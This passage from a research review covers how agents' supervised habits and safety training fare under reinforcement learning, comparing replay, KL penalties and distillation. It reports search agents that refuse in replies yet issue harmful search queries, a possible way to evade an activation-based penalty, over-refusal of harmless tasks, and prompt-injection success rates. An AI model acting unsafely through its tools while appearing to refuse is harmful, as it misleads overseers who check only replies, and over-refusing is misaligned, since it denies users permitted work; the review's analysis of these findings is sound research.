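Shen and colleagues also trained models with KL coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01. In mathematics, both penalties reduced the attained gain and still left more unrecovered loss than replay did. In programming, the starting model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts. The stronger penalty preserved most of that ability, but the model learned much less. This fits the limits of a fixed reference, which can protect what the starting model could do but does not include what the model learned later.

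Replay also allowed higher learning rates. In mathematics, training with replay remained stable at learning rates of $3\times10^{-6}$ and $6\times10^{-6}$. Ordinary GRPO collapsed at both, and adding a KL penalty did not reliably prevent this.

Another test suggests that the stored text itself matters. Shen and colleagues used the average of each problem's past rewards as the baseline for the advantage, so a group of attempts could produce an update even if all of them failed. In programming, this improved accuracy over ordinary training but left far more of the loss unrecovered than replay did. The reward history can discourage current failures, but it contains no successful solution for the model to relearn.

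The models had at most eight billion parameters and used no tools. Shen and colleagues also report only one training run per setting. The reduction from 17.5 to 4.5 points is large, but the smaller differences in accuracy, such as 0.2 points for Llama in mathematics, could be due to chance.

### What replay would keep in a tool-using agent

Replay preserves successful rollouts from reinforcement learning, not the original demonstrations. A rollout is stored because its answer was correct, however the agent behaved along the way. In the worked example for the selection equation, the agent called tools half the time, but only a third of its correct rollouts used one. Replaying those successes would pull tool use towards one third, the rate selection would have produced anyway.

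Replay might still have limited the collapse in Hu and colleagues' agents, because their tool use fell further than the equation predicts. The published accuracies imply that before reinforcement learning, the second agent used tools in about 46 percent of its correct rollouts and the third in about 28 percent. After training, they called tools on 21 and 5 percent of questions. Replaying stored early successes would have pulled tool use towards the higher figures.

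However, the store changes during training. If it holds two tool-using successes and two direct ones for a question, and the agent then adds sixteen direct ones, only 10 percent of random draws will be tool-using successes. A developer could prevent this by sampling the two kinds in a fixed ratio, but would have to decide which behaviour to protect. A correct answer with a pointless tool call would also still count as a tool-using success.

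If the reward counts honest admissions of failure and refusals as wrong, the replay store would contain no examples of either to preserve. The original supervised examples can fill that gap if they are good. An objective could include both, with supervised examples for behaviour that isn't rewarded and replay for skills learned during training.

### How to test whether conduct survives

The comparisons by Limozin and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues did not involve tools, so they cannot settle whether a supervised term preserves tool habits. A direct test would measure the habits of one supervised agent, then train several copies of it on the same tasks.

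| Addition to reinforcement learning | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How much the habit drifts without help |
| KL penalty towards the supervised checkpoint | Whether a general restraint is enough |
| Supervised examples that show the habit | Whether the mixed-data objective preserves it |
| The same number of examples without the habit | Whether the content of the examples matters, or any supervised text steadies training |
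| Replay of successful rollouts | Whether the agent's own successes preserve it |

Without the fourth row, a researcher could conclude that the examples preserved a habit when they had only slowed the agent's learning. For the same reason, the test should compare copies both at equal accuracy and after equal training, and try several values of $\mu$.

The experiment should also include habits that relate differently to the reward: one that lowers accuracy, one that doesn't affect it, and one that the training tasks never exercise, such as leaving an unsuitable tool alone. The test questions must not overlap with the stored examples, or an agent could pass by memorising them. For tool use, the researchers would need to record the tool initiation rate, whether calls run successfully, and whether they help.

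Researchers need about 350 questions per copy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in a habit from 70 to 60 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. That sample size accounts only for chance variation in which questions they ask. Accounting for differences between training runs requires several seeds for each row of the table, which multiplies the number of runs in an experiment that already needs five for every habit dataset and value of $\mu$.

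## Can a teacher model prevent or repair the loss?

On-policy distillation uses a teacher model to train the agent on situations the agent reaches itself, which stored examples may not cover. The teacher can be a larger model or an earlier checkpoint of the same agent. The teacher's weights stay fixed while the agent, called the student, learns.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a practical guide from an AI company, describes the method in four steps:

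1. The student attempts a task, as in reinforcement learning.
2. The teacher reads the rollout and calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens, given everything before it.
3. The trainer gives each token its own advantage, which is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

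For a tool-using agent, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t m_t\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $h_t$ is all the text before token $t$, and $m_t$ masks tool outputs as before. Suppose the teacher calls a tool half the time and the student does so 5 percent of the time. A tool call then has an advantage of $\ln(0.5/0.05) = +2.30$, and a direct answer has $\ln(0.5/0.95) = -0.64$. Whether the final answer was right makes no difference.

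| Method | Who writes the training text | Feedback | Ideal end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on stored examples | Demonstrator | Every token | The demonstrator |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Agent | One reward per rollout, plus the penalty | The reference policy, shifted towards higher reward |
| On-policy distillation | Agent | Every token | The teacher |

Distillation requires little change to software that already supports a KL penalty, since the teacher replaces the reference policy and the task reward is removed. Removing the reward makes a large difference when, for example, calling a tool lowers accuracy. Tool use can then fall under a KL penalty, whereas distillation from the supervised checkpoint trains the model towards the original rate of tool use despite the lower accuracy.

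Like the usual KL penalty, this loss does little to restore a habit that has become very rare. A developer should therefore distil before the habit becomes that rare, or put the teacher first in the divergence.

Scoring tokens one at a time also limits what the teacher can correct. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a model gave a wrong solution to a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher penalised the phrases that began the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong answer, which was predictable by then. Similarly, if an agent searches for the wrong person, the teacher may not penalise the rest of the rollout.

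### Earlier checkpoints as teachers

Thinking Machines Lab used an earlier checkpoint to repair damage from supervised training. It trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, which taught the model new facts but made it worse at following instructions. It then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B on general chat prompts.

| Model | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
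| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six lost points, and the model's knowledge of the company also improved. The guide doesn't report a result for distilling the documents-only model, which had lost 40 points. In another test, supervised training on a model's own stored responses made it worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. Stored responses no longer match the model once its weights change. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by generating new text from the current model throughout training.

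Developers of large models use earlier checkpoints to repair damage between stages of reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model for coding agents, describes a final distillation stage. The teachers are the final checkpoints of earlier supervised and reinforcement-learning stages, and each training prompt comes from its teacher's own data. Training needs only one rollout per prompt because the advantage comes from the teacher instead of from comparing a group of rollouts. The report's description of this stage doesn't include before-and-after scores.

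*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives figures for a 30-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained by reinforcement learning in several stages, most of them without a KL penalty. Some stages shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its mathematics, and training on human preferences could make it worse at following instructions. NVIDIA added a distillation stage with three teachers, using the original supervised checkpoint as the teacher for mathematics.

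In a test on mathematics alone, distillation from that checkpoint raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 89.9 to 92.0 percent within 30 updates, matching the teacher. GRPO reached 91.0 percent after 25 updates. AIME has 30 problems, so the gain from distillation equals about two-thirds of a problem. On the hard prompts in ArenaHard, a test of open-ended responses, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 updates, while reinforcement learning from human feedback reached 80.7 in 160. However, the comparison excludes the updates used to train the teacher.

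NVIDIA followed distillation with further reinforcement learning on human preferences, long documents, programming and software engineering. Any of these stages could have caused new drift.

Many other developers use on-policy distillation to combine specialists. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra as examples. Their teachers are usually the same size as the student but trained further in one domain. According to RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, MAI-Thinking-1's developers instead combined specialists through supervised training on their outputs.

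### Skills gained and lost within one run

Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-OPD*, looked for skills that an agent gains and then loses during a single GRPO run. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer questions from HotpotQA with a search tool, saved a checkpoint every five updates, and tested all 100 checkpoints on the same held-out questions. The final checkpoint answered 2,808 questions correctly, but 4,553 questions, 62 percent more, were each answered correctly by at least three checkpoints.

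That gap probably overstates the loss. If each of the 100 checkpoints had an independent 5 percent chance of answering a question correctly, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least three did so, even though none had really learned it. Shen and colleagues' measure in the previous section handles this better because it estimates success rates from repeated attempts.

To recover lost skills, Bian and colleagues start from the checkpoint with the best validation score and use the run's saved checkpoints as possible teachers. Every few updates, the trainer picks the teacher that solves the most validation problems the student fails, with extra weight on problems that recent teachers could not solve. The best choice can be an older, less accurate checkpoint. In one run, the most accurate teacher, from update 490, could solve 57 of the problems the student failed, while one from update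 250 could solve 78.

The trainer then has both models attempt each training problem several times. The student trains on a problem only if the teacher solves it more often, and only on its own failed attempts. For example, if the teacher succeeds in five of eight attempts and the student in three, the student trains on its five failures. If the student succeeds in six, it doesn't train on that problem.

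The table gives results for the 3B model, in percent except for SciWorld's score.

| Domain | Before training | GRPO | Agentic-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered by searching (seven benchmarks) | 26.0 | 35.6 | 38.4 |
| Mathematics with a Python tool (five benchmarks) | 18.9 | 26.1 | 32.1 |
| WebShop, online shopping | 6.5 | 71.8 | 75.0 |
| SciWorld, text-based science tasks | 4.8 | 14.4 | 18.0 |
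| ALFWorld, text-based household tasks | 19.5 | 88.5 | 91.0 |

On the search benchmarks, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 38.8 to 46.2 percent, and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 47.8 to 50.4 percent.

The filters account for most of the gain. On Natural Questions, one of the search benchmarks, the full distillation method raised accuracy from 42.1 to 45.4 percent, but without the filters it reached only 42.7. Averaging checkpoints' weights with DARE-TIES reached 43.7 percent with no further training. GTR-Turbo, the best alternative, alternates this averaging with more reinforcement learning and reached 45.0 percent, only slightly below the full distillation method.

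Distillation also caused new losses. On 2,000 validation questions, the four-billion-parameter student recovered 60 but lost 45 it had previously answered. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six, and Bian and colleagues had used the same questions to choose the best checkpoint. In ALFWorld, success on tasks that involve heating an object fell from 96 to 92 percent.

The method takes a lot of compute because the trainer discards most rollouts. If one student rollout in ten passes the filters, the trainer generates about 20 rollouts, half of them from the teacher, for each one the student trains on. Replaying stored successes, as Shen and colleagues do, avoids running a second model.

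Agentic-OPD restores an agent's ability to solve tasks, but not necessarily its supervised behaviour. If an agent stops calling tools but still answers correctly, its rollouts count as successes and the filters remove them. Restoring the habit of calling tools would require a teacher that still has it, such as the supervised checkpoint, and filters that check for tool calls instead of correct answers.

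### Checking a tool call before it runs

In ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher scores a tool call after the tool has run. If the call was wrong, its output is already in the context and shapes everything that follows. Correcting the call afterwards doesn't help, because the output would no longer match the corrected call.

Park, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents*, check the call before it runs. They build each rollout as follows:

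1. The student writes a chunk of up to 128 tokens.
2. The trainer goes through the chunk in order and keeps each token that is among the teacher's three most likely choices.
3. At the first token that is not, the trainer substitutes the teacher's most likely token and deletes the rest of the chunk. The student continues from there.
4. When the turn is complete, the trainer commits it, meaning that its text can no longer change. Only then does the software run any tool call in the turn.

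Suppose a user asks for Friday's weather in Oslo and the student starts to write forecast(city: Bergen, day: Friday). If "Bergen" is not among the teacher's three most likely tokens, the trainer replaces it with "Oslo" and the student rewrites the rest of the call, so the forecast for Bergen never enters the context.

The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every token in the committed turns, but not for tool outputs. The loss uses the forward KL divergence, KL(teacher ‖ student), so it can strengthen actions the student almost never takes.

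Park and colleagues tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that searches for text and a two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model that zooms in on images. Each learned from a 32-billion-parameter teacher through distillation and was then trained by reinforcement learning. They compared these models with students given the same reinforcement learning after ordinary on-policy distillation or no distillation. The table gives average accuracy over four attempts, then the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of them.

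| Training | Search | Images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5%, 30.8% | 58.7%, 67.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5%, 32.7% | 61.9%, 68.1% |
| Ordinary distillation, then reinforcement learning | 23.3%, 32.1% | 58.3%, 67.2% |
| Persistent Teacher Anchoring, then reinforcement learning | 24.5%, 34.6% | 63.6%, 70.0% |

Park and colleagues' method gained only one to two points over reinforcement learning alone, and it had an extra training stage. They emphasise its lead over ordinary distillation, which is 2.5 and 2.8 points on the second measure, but ordinary distillation did worse than no distillation in every column. Each result comes from one training run.

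Corrections inside tool calls seem to matter most. In the image task, they changed only 0.8 percent of the tokens the student trained on. When the trainer kept the student's original calls instead, average accuracy before reinforcement learning fell from 61.0 to 51.2 percent. This was lower than the 57.8 percent reached by ordinary distillation, so leaving rejected calls in otherwise corrected text may have caused a separate problem.

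Persistent Teacher Anchoring affects only the policy that reinforcement learning starts from. The teacher is absent during reinforcement learning, and Park and colleagues used no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so the agent can then drift as freely as any other. On the image benchmarks, reinforcement learning made the anchored student more reliable but somewhat less varied. Its average accuracy rose from 61.0 to 63.6 percent, while the share of questions it solved at least once in four attempts fell from 71.6 to 70.0 percent. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), on a model built to run on personal devices, also describes on-policy distillation between supervised training and reinforcement learning, and the same limit applies there.

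Correcting bad calls in advance also means the student never encounters their consequences, so it gets no practice recovering from them until reinforcement learning begins. The method also adds computation because the teacher has to check every chunk. In the image task, a rollout needed about 109 checks early in training and 77 later. Park and colleagues start future rollouts while slower ones finish, which raised throughput by 24 percent but did not reduce the teacher's work.

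### What the teacher passes on

Thinking Machines Lab calls the distillation loss "unhackable", in the sense that a low loss always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. That behaviour includes the teacher's faults, so a supervised checkpoint that ignores error messages, like the one Lv and colleagues studied, would train the student to ignore them again.

In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher's forgetting the student inherits. They trained three copies of Qwen3-8B on different mathematics datasets with GRPO, then distilled each copy back into the original model. The students reached 97 percent of their teachers' scores on the easier benchmarks. On harder competition problems, the teachers scored an average of 11.4 points below the original model, and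 the students scored 8.6 points below it. Part of this pattern comes from how they grouped the benchmarks, because a benchmark counted as outside the training range only if at least one teacher scored below the original model on it.

A better teacher alone did not solve the problem. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, students trained on the same narrow datasets still lost 3.0 points on the harder problems. When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of one dataset with more varied problems, the student matched or beat all of the original model's scores. The prompts therefore matter too, because the teacher can correct the student only in situations the prompts lead to.

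Wang and colleagues also used the original model as a second teacher on programming prompts. For a student trained on school mathematics, this raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 60.8 to 67.5 percent and lowered its score on the school problems by 0.2 points. The original model scored 65.8 percent on AIME 2025, so the student answered four more of the 240 attempts correctly.

### Old conduct and new skill

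Distilling from an earlier checkpoint on every task would remove new skills along with unwanted habits, because that checkpoint lacks whatever the agent has learned since. Adding the latest checkpoint as a second teacher is a compromise. If both teachers score the same prompts with equal weight, the best policy is proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_{\text{old}}\,\pi_{\text{new}}}$. For example, if the old checkpoint calls tools 70 percent of the time and the new one 20 percent, the student would call them 43 percent of the time.

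Developers usually avoid this by giving each teacher its own prompts, but the two sets of updates can still conflict because they change the same weights. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) studied two specialised Qwen3 models in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*. One had learned medicine through supervised training and reinforcement learning, and the other role-play through supervised training. In each case, the original model was the teacher on general prompts and the specialised model the teacher on prompts from its field.

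The gradients from general and specialised prompts mostly pointed in opposing directions. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two kinds of prompt in separate updates, with three general updates for every specialised one, and concentrated on rollouts where student and teacher differed most. The table compares this method with ordinary distillation from both teachers.

| Measure | Medical model | Role-play model |
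|---|---|---|
| Following instructions: original model | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Following instructions: after specialisation | 49.0 | 67.7 |
| Following instructions: ordinary distillation | 48.1 | 79.7 |
| Following instructions: alternating updates | 59.9 | 80.4 |
| Specialist skill: after specialisation | 54.5 | 41.1 |
| Specialist skill: alternating updates | 54.7 | 45.0 |

Both models kept their new skills. The role-play model recovered about four-fifths of its lost ability to follow instructions, but the medical model recovered less than a third, and none of it with ordinary distillation. This may be because the medical model had almost stopped behaving in the old way, and the training loss has little effect in that case. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

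Separate prompts are less useful for a tool-use habit, because the old behaviour and the new skill appear on the same tasks. Distilling whole rollouts from the supervised checkpoint could restore the tool calls in Hu and colleagues' agents, but also the weaker reasoning around them. A developer could instead apply the distillation loss only where the agent chooses between calling a tool and answering directly, and train the rest of the rollout on the reward. The developer could still reset the reference policy during a long run, as long as they kept the supervised checkpoint as the teacher.

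## Does safety training survive reinforcement learning on tool use?

When an agent is rewarded for correct answers, a refusal counts as a failure. In search training, the reward also favours queries that closely repeat the user's question, because these tend to retrieve a passage with the answer. An agent that learns to turn every harmless question into a search may do the same with a request it should decline.

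In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a reward of this kind. A correct answer in the required format, which included a search, scored 1. A wrong answer in that format scored 0.3 if a retrieved passage contained the right answer and 0.2 otherwise. A rollout with no answer and the wrong format scored 0. An agent could therefore get some reward by copying the question into the search query, even if its final answer was wrong, but none for a plain refusal.

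### Agents that refuse in words but search anyway

Yang and colleagues started with instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), which had already learned to refuse harmful requests. They trained these models with PPO and GRPO on two sets of factual questions, having them search either a copy of Wikipedia or the live web.

They then tested the agents on harmful requests from public benchmarks. A judge model scored how firmly each response refused, how safe it was overall and how safe each search query was, from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample of 100 requests (0.82 to 0.88), although the raters were stricter.

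The table gives scores for requests as written and for a diagnostic condition that makes the agent search before it can refuse.

| Model | Refusal, as written | Search safety, as written | Refusal, search first | Search safety, search first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8 | – | 75.3 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 7B, after reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen 14B, after reinforcement learning | 94.5 | 22.8 | 77.0 | 8.8 |
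| Qwen 32B, after reinforcement learning | 96.0 | 51.0 | 80.8 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | 96.2 | – | 79.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3B, after reinforcement learning | 97.1 | 41.3 | 74.0 | 12.6 |

Reinforcement learning left the two smaller models' refusal scores about the same on requests as written. With web search, Qwen 7B scored slightly lower than the instruction-tuned model, at 91.1 compared with 95.8. However, an agent could refuse a request and still make harmful searches. The 14B agent refused firmly in its replies, but its search queries scored only 22.8. A developer who read only the final replies would have missed this. The study doesn't report search scores for the instruction-tuned models, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour came from reinforcement learning.

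The paper's abstract reports a fall in search safety of up to 68.6 percent for Qwen relative to the instruction-tuned model, but this figure matches the trained agent's own drop from 72.3 to 22.7 when made to search first. The instruction-tuned model scored only 37.0 in that condition, so the difference between the two models is about 14 points for Qwen and 10 for Llama. Even these differences may be overstated, because the table shows the version of the condition with the lowest search safety for each of the two smaller trained agents. In other versions that made the agent search before refusing, trained Qwen scored between 29 and 39.

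There is better evidence that reinforcement learning on tool use makes agents less safe than there is for the size of the effect. Yang and colleagues trained 16 combinations of model, algorithm and search tool, once each, and report that the trained agents searched less safely than the instruction-tuned models in every combination. Across checkpoints from 200 GRPO updates, accuracy on ordinary questions rose as search safety fell. The trained agents tended to follow one harmful query with more specific ones, whereas the instruction-tuned models more often turned to a harmless topic, such as the legal consequences of the act.

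GRPO did more damage than PPO on average. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit. But their GRPO runs allowed four searches per rollout and their PPO runs only two, and the learning rates also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

### What the KL penalty did not measure

The main experiments used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which did not prevent the change. The researchers did not compare different values, so the results provide little evidence about stronger penalties.

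The trainer measures divergence only on the training tasks, which included no harmful requests. A stronger penalty could therefore protect refusals only indirectly, by limiting how much the agent's handling of harmless questions changed.

A developer could close this gap by adding harmful requests to the training prompts and applying only the KL penalty to them, with no task reward. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

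### Penalising an internal direction

Their own remedy uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Before reinforcement learning, they recorded the instruction-tuned model's activations at the marker that opens a search. For Llama, they averaged the activations separately for harmful and harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction linked to harmful searches. For Qwen, they compared activations on harmful requests with and without the diagnostic condition.

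The researchers tested whether these directions affect behaviour by adding them to the activations of the instruction-tuned models while the models were writing. Search safety in the diagnostic condition rose from 36.1 to 64.5 for Qwen and from 27.6 to 54.5 for Llama. By the paper's definitions, adding the direction should have made the searches more harmful, so one of the steps probably uses the opposite sign. Anyone repeating the method would need to check the sign.

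During training, the reward becomes

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\max\big(0, \cos(h, d)\big)$$

where $h$ is the activation at the search marker, $d$ is the harmful direction and $\lambda$ is 16. The trainer computes $h$ with a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model, so the agent can avoid the penalty only by writing different text.

All the training questions were harmless, but about 10 percent of Qwen's searches and 14 percent of Llama's still fell on the harmful side. The average cosine was about 0.04, which subtracts 0.64 from the reward, compared with 1 for a correct answer. By update 50, fewer than 1 percent of Qwen's searches received a penalty.

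| Score when made to search first | Qwen 7B, instruction-tuned | Qwen 7B, trained with the penalty | Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3B, trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 75.3 | 74.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Answer safety | 74.8 | 74.3 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| Search safety | 37.0 | 39.7 | 22.5 | 24.8 |

Reinforcement learning had reduced search safety, and the penalty brought it back to the level of the instruction-tuned model with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The penalty added only 0.3 percent to the computation in each update. But search scores of 40 and 25 out of 100 are poor, so the agents are still not safe when they use search.

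The control experiment is also weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues replaced the harmful direction with a random one and found no benefit. But none of the 30,016 training searches had a positive cosine with the random direction, so the penalty was always zero, which is equivalent to training without one. A fair control would penalise an unrelated direction about as often as the harmful one. The experiments with the direction penalty used a KL coefficient of 0.01, ten times that of the main runs. If the control did too, the stronger KL penalty did not protect search safety either.

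The trainer cuts the text off at the search marker, so the penalty for a search does not depend on the wording of the query. An agent could in principle write a harmless lead-in and then a harmful query. The researchers tested only one-sentence requests and one kind of tool, and they did not test attacks designed to get around the penalty.

### Studies in which refusals survived

Two studies of training on mathematics and programming found much less damage to safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training on five sets of harmful prompts. The share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. It rose by 24.8 points in models that instead received supervised training on reasoning examples.

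The average hides differences between the starting models. The next table gives the share of harmful responses on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
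| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, programming | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The large improvements came from a specialised mathematics model that already answered most harmful prompts, so it had little safety training to lose. All three instruction-tuned models became slightly less safe after reinforcement learning. The 32B model's rise of 5.8 points is well outside sampling error, but its rate changed by 2.5 points or less on the other four sets, which are much smaller. Reinforcement learning still did far less harm than supervised training, although other teams trained the two supervised models on different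 data.

Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that safety does not change. For one prompt, let $s$ be the safety of a response and $g$ its chance of earning the reward. Under the KL-penalised optimum, average safety changes by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s,\, e^{g/\beta})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{g/\beta}]}$$

with both quantities calculated under the reference policy. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. This holds trivially for a harmful prompt that earns no reward whatever the model writes. But the proof, like the selection equation, ignores the weights that prompts share. By its reasoning, training on harmless questions could not have changed how Yang and colleagues' agents searched on harmful requests.

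Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) make a better-matched comparison in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four instruction-tuned models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on the same mathematics and programming datasets, using either supervised training or GRPO. They then measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, flattery and acceptance of correction.

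Supervised training changed the scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points in either direction, and GRPO by 1.5. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 clearly shifted after supervised training and 3 after GRPO. All three GRPO shifts were in Llama 3.1 8B, which became better at refusing disguised harmful requests and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but invented facts more often.

Elcock and colleagues also added a KL penalty to supervised training for two of the models. The counts below cover 112 more detailed measurements, so the averages are not directly comparable with those above.

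| KL coefficient | Average change | Measurements that clearly shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 points | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 points | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 points | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 points | 13 |

A strong penalty halved the drift but also reversed some improvements, while a weak one made little difference. The GRPO runs used a penalty coefficient of only 0.005 and drifted less than the penalised supervised runs. This suggests that the penalty was not the main reason for GRPO's lower drift, but every GRPO run used a penalty, so this is unconfirmed.

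Refusals could survive in these two studies and still fail in a search agent, because the training and the tests were different.

| Study | Training tasks | Tools | KL coefficient in reinforcement learning | What the safety tests examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Factual questions | Search | 0.001 | Responses and search queries |
| Cho and colleagues | Mathematics, programming | None | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Responses |
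| Elcock and colleagues | Mathematics, programming | None | 0.005 | Responses and multiple-choice answers |

The two favourable results give a developer some reassurance about an agent's responses after reinforcement learning, but very little about its tool use. Training a model to solve equations does not teach it to turn a request into a search query, and a test that examines only the response would also have found little wrong with Yang and colleagues' agents when requests were left as written.

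### Rewarding refusals directly

A developer can also make safe conduct part of the reward. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a method from Microsoft Research. At each step, the agent writes a plan, may write a separate safety check, and then calls a tool, gives its answer or refuses. Refusing is a tool call that ends the task, so the reward can reinforce it like any other action.

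The training tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful and harmless tasks for agents. For each task, the trainer samples four rollouts, and another model compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A rollout scores 1 for each win and 0.5 for each tie. The trainer also rewards correct format and penalises long turns.

Comparing rollouts in pairs produces fewer groups that give no training signal than a pass-or-fail judge would, but it rewards the best rollout even if all four are unsafe. If one rollout beats the other three, which tie with each other, the scores are 3, 1, 1 and 1. The winner's advantage is then +1.73, whether it was a proper refusal or only the least harmful of four harmful attempts.

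The table compares each model before and after training. An injection is an instruction that an attacker has planted, here in the user's prompt.

| Model | Refused harmful tasks | Refused harmless tasks | Injections that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 87% | 13 → 15% | 55 → 42% | 90 → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86 → 89% | 13 → 23% | 46 → 29% | 44 → 85% |
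| Phi-4 | 94 → 88% | 43 → 19% | 19 → 28% | 78 → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98 → 98% | 34 → 39% | 31 → 26% | 84 → 79% |

Phi-4 became less safe. It had refused too many harmless tasks, and training made it more willing to act on harmful ones as well.

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-7B run six times, which few studies in this field do. The refusal rate on harmful tasks ranged from 75 to 94 percent, so the weakest run was barely better than the untrained model. Completion of harmless tasks averaged 92 percent across those runs, so the fall to 84 percent in the table was probably due to chance. Removing the separate safety check lowered the refusal rate to 59 percent, a larger effect than the variation between runs, although the model could still reason about safety in its ordinary plan.

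Some of the benefit may not need training. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused none of the harmful tasks when used as an ordinary tool-calling agent. With the MOSAIC instructions and refusal tool, it refused 92 percent of them, but also 19 percent of the harmless tasks.

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues at Ant Group, 2025) adds a third option for requests that are legitimate but risky, such as deleting files. The agent must ask the user for confirmation before acting. It trains in a sandbox, a simulated environment where tool calls can do no real harm, with a simulated user who answers yes or no at random. For a risky request, the agent earns the reward only if it asks and then follows the answer. For a harmless request, it gets no reward if it asks, which discourages it from asking every time.

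The table gives scores for instruction-tuned models before and after training against both malicious users and malicious tools.

| Test | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests, team's own test | 0.9 → 99.9 | 5.6 → 99.2 |
| Risky requests, team's own test | 0 → 97.3 | 0 → 86.2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 15.3 → 50.1 | 31.9 → 43.5 |
| InjecAgent, malicious tool outputs (lower is better) | 36.8 → 28.3 | 12.4 → 3.0 |
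| Harmless tasks, team's own test | 56.0 → 92.5 | 75.0 → 94.6 |
| BFCL, function calling | 95.3 → 91.3 | 95.5 → 67.3 |
| BFCL-Live, function calling | 75.2 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 42.2 |

Sha and colleagues' agents scored almost perfectly on the team's own safety tests but much lower on public ones. DeepSeek's model wrote the training requests and many of the team's test requests, so the agents may have learned to recognise that model's style. The 14B agent also lost 28 points on BFCL and 33 on BFCL-Live, although Sha and colleagues conclude that the agents kept their usefulness.

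Both methods show that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to refuse. Neither team went on to train its agents on ordinary tool tasks, so the experiments do not show whether the refusals would survive that training. A cautious developer would keep some safety tasks in every later stage.

### When the reward teaches misconduct

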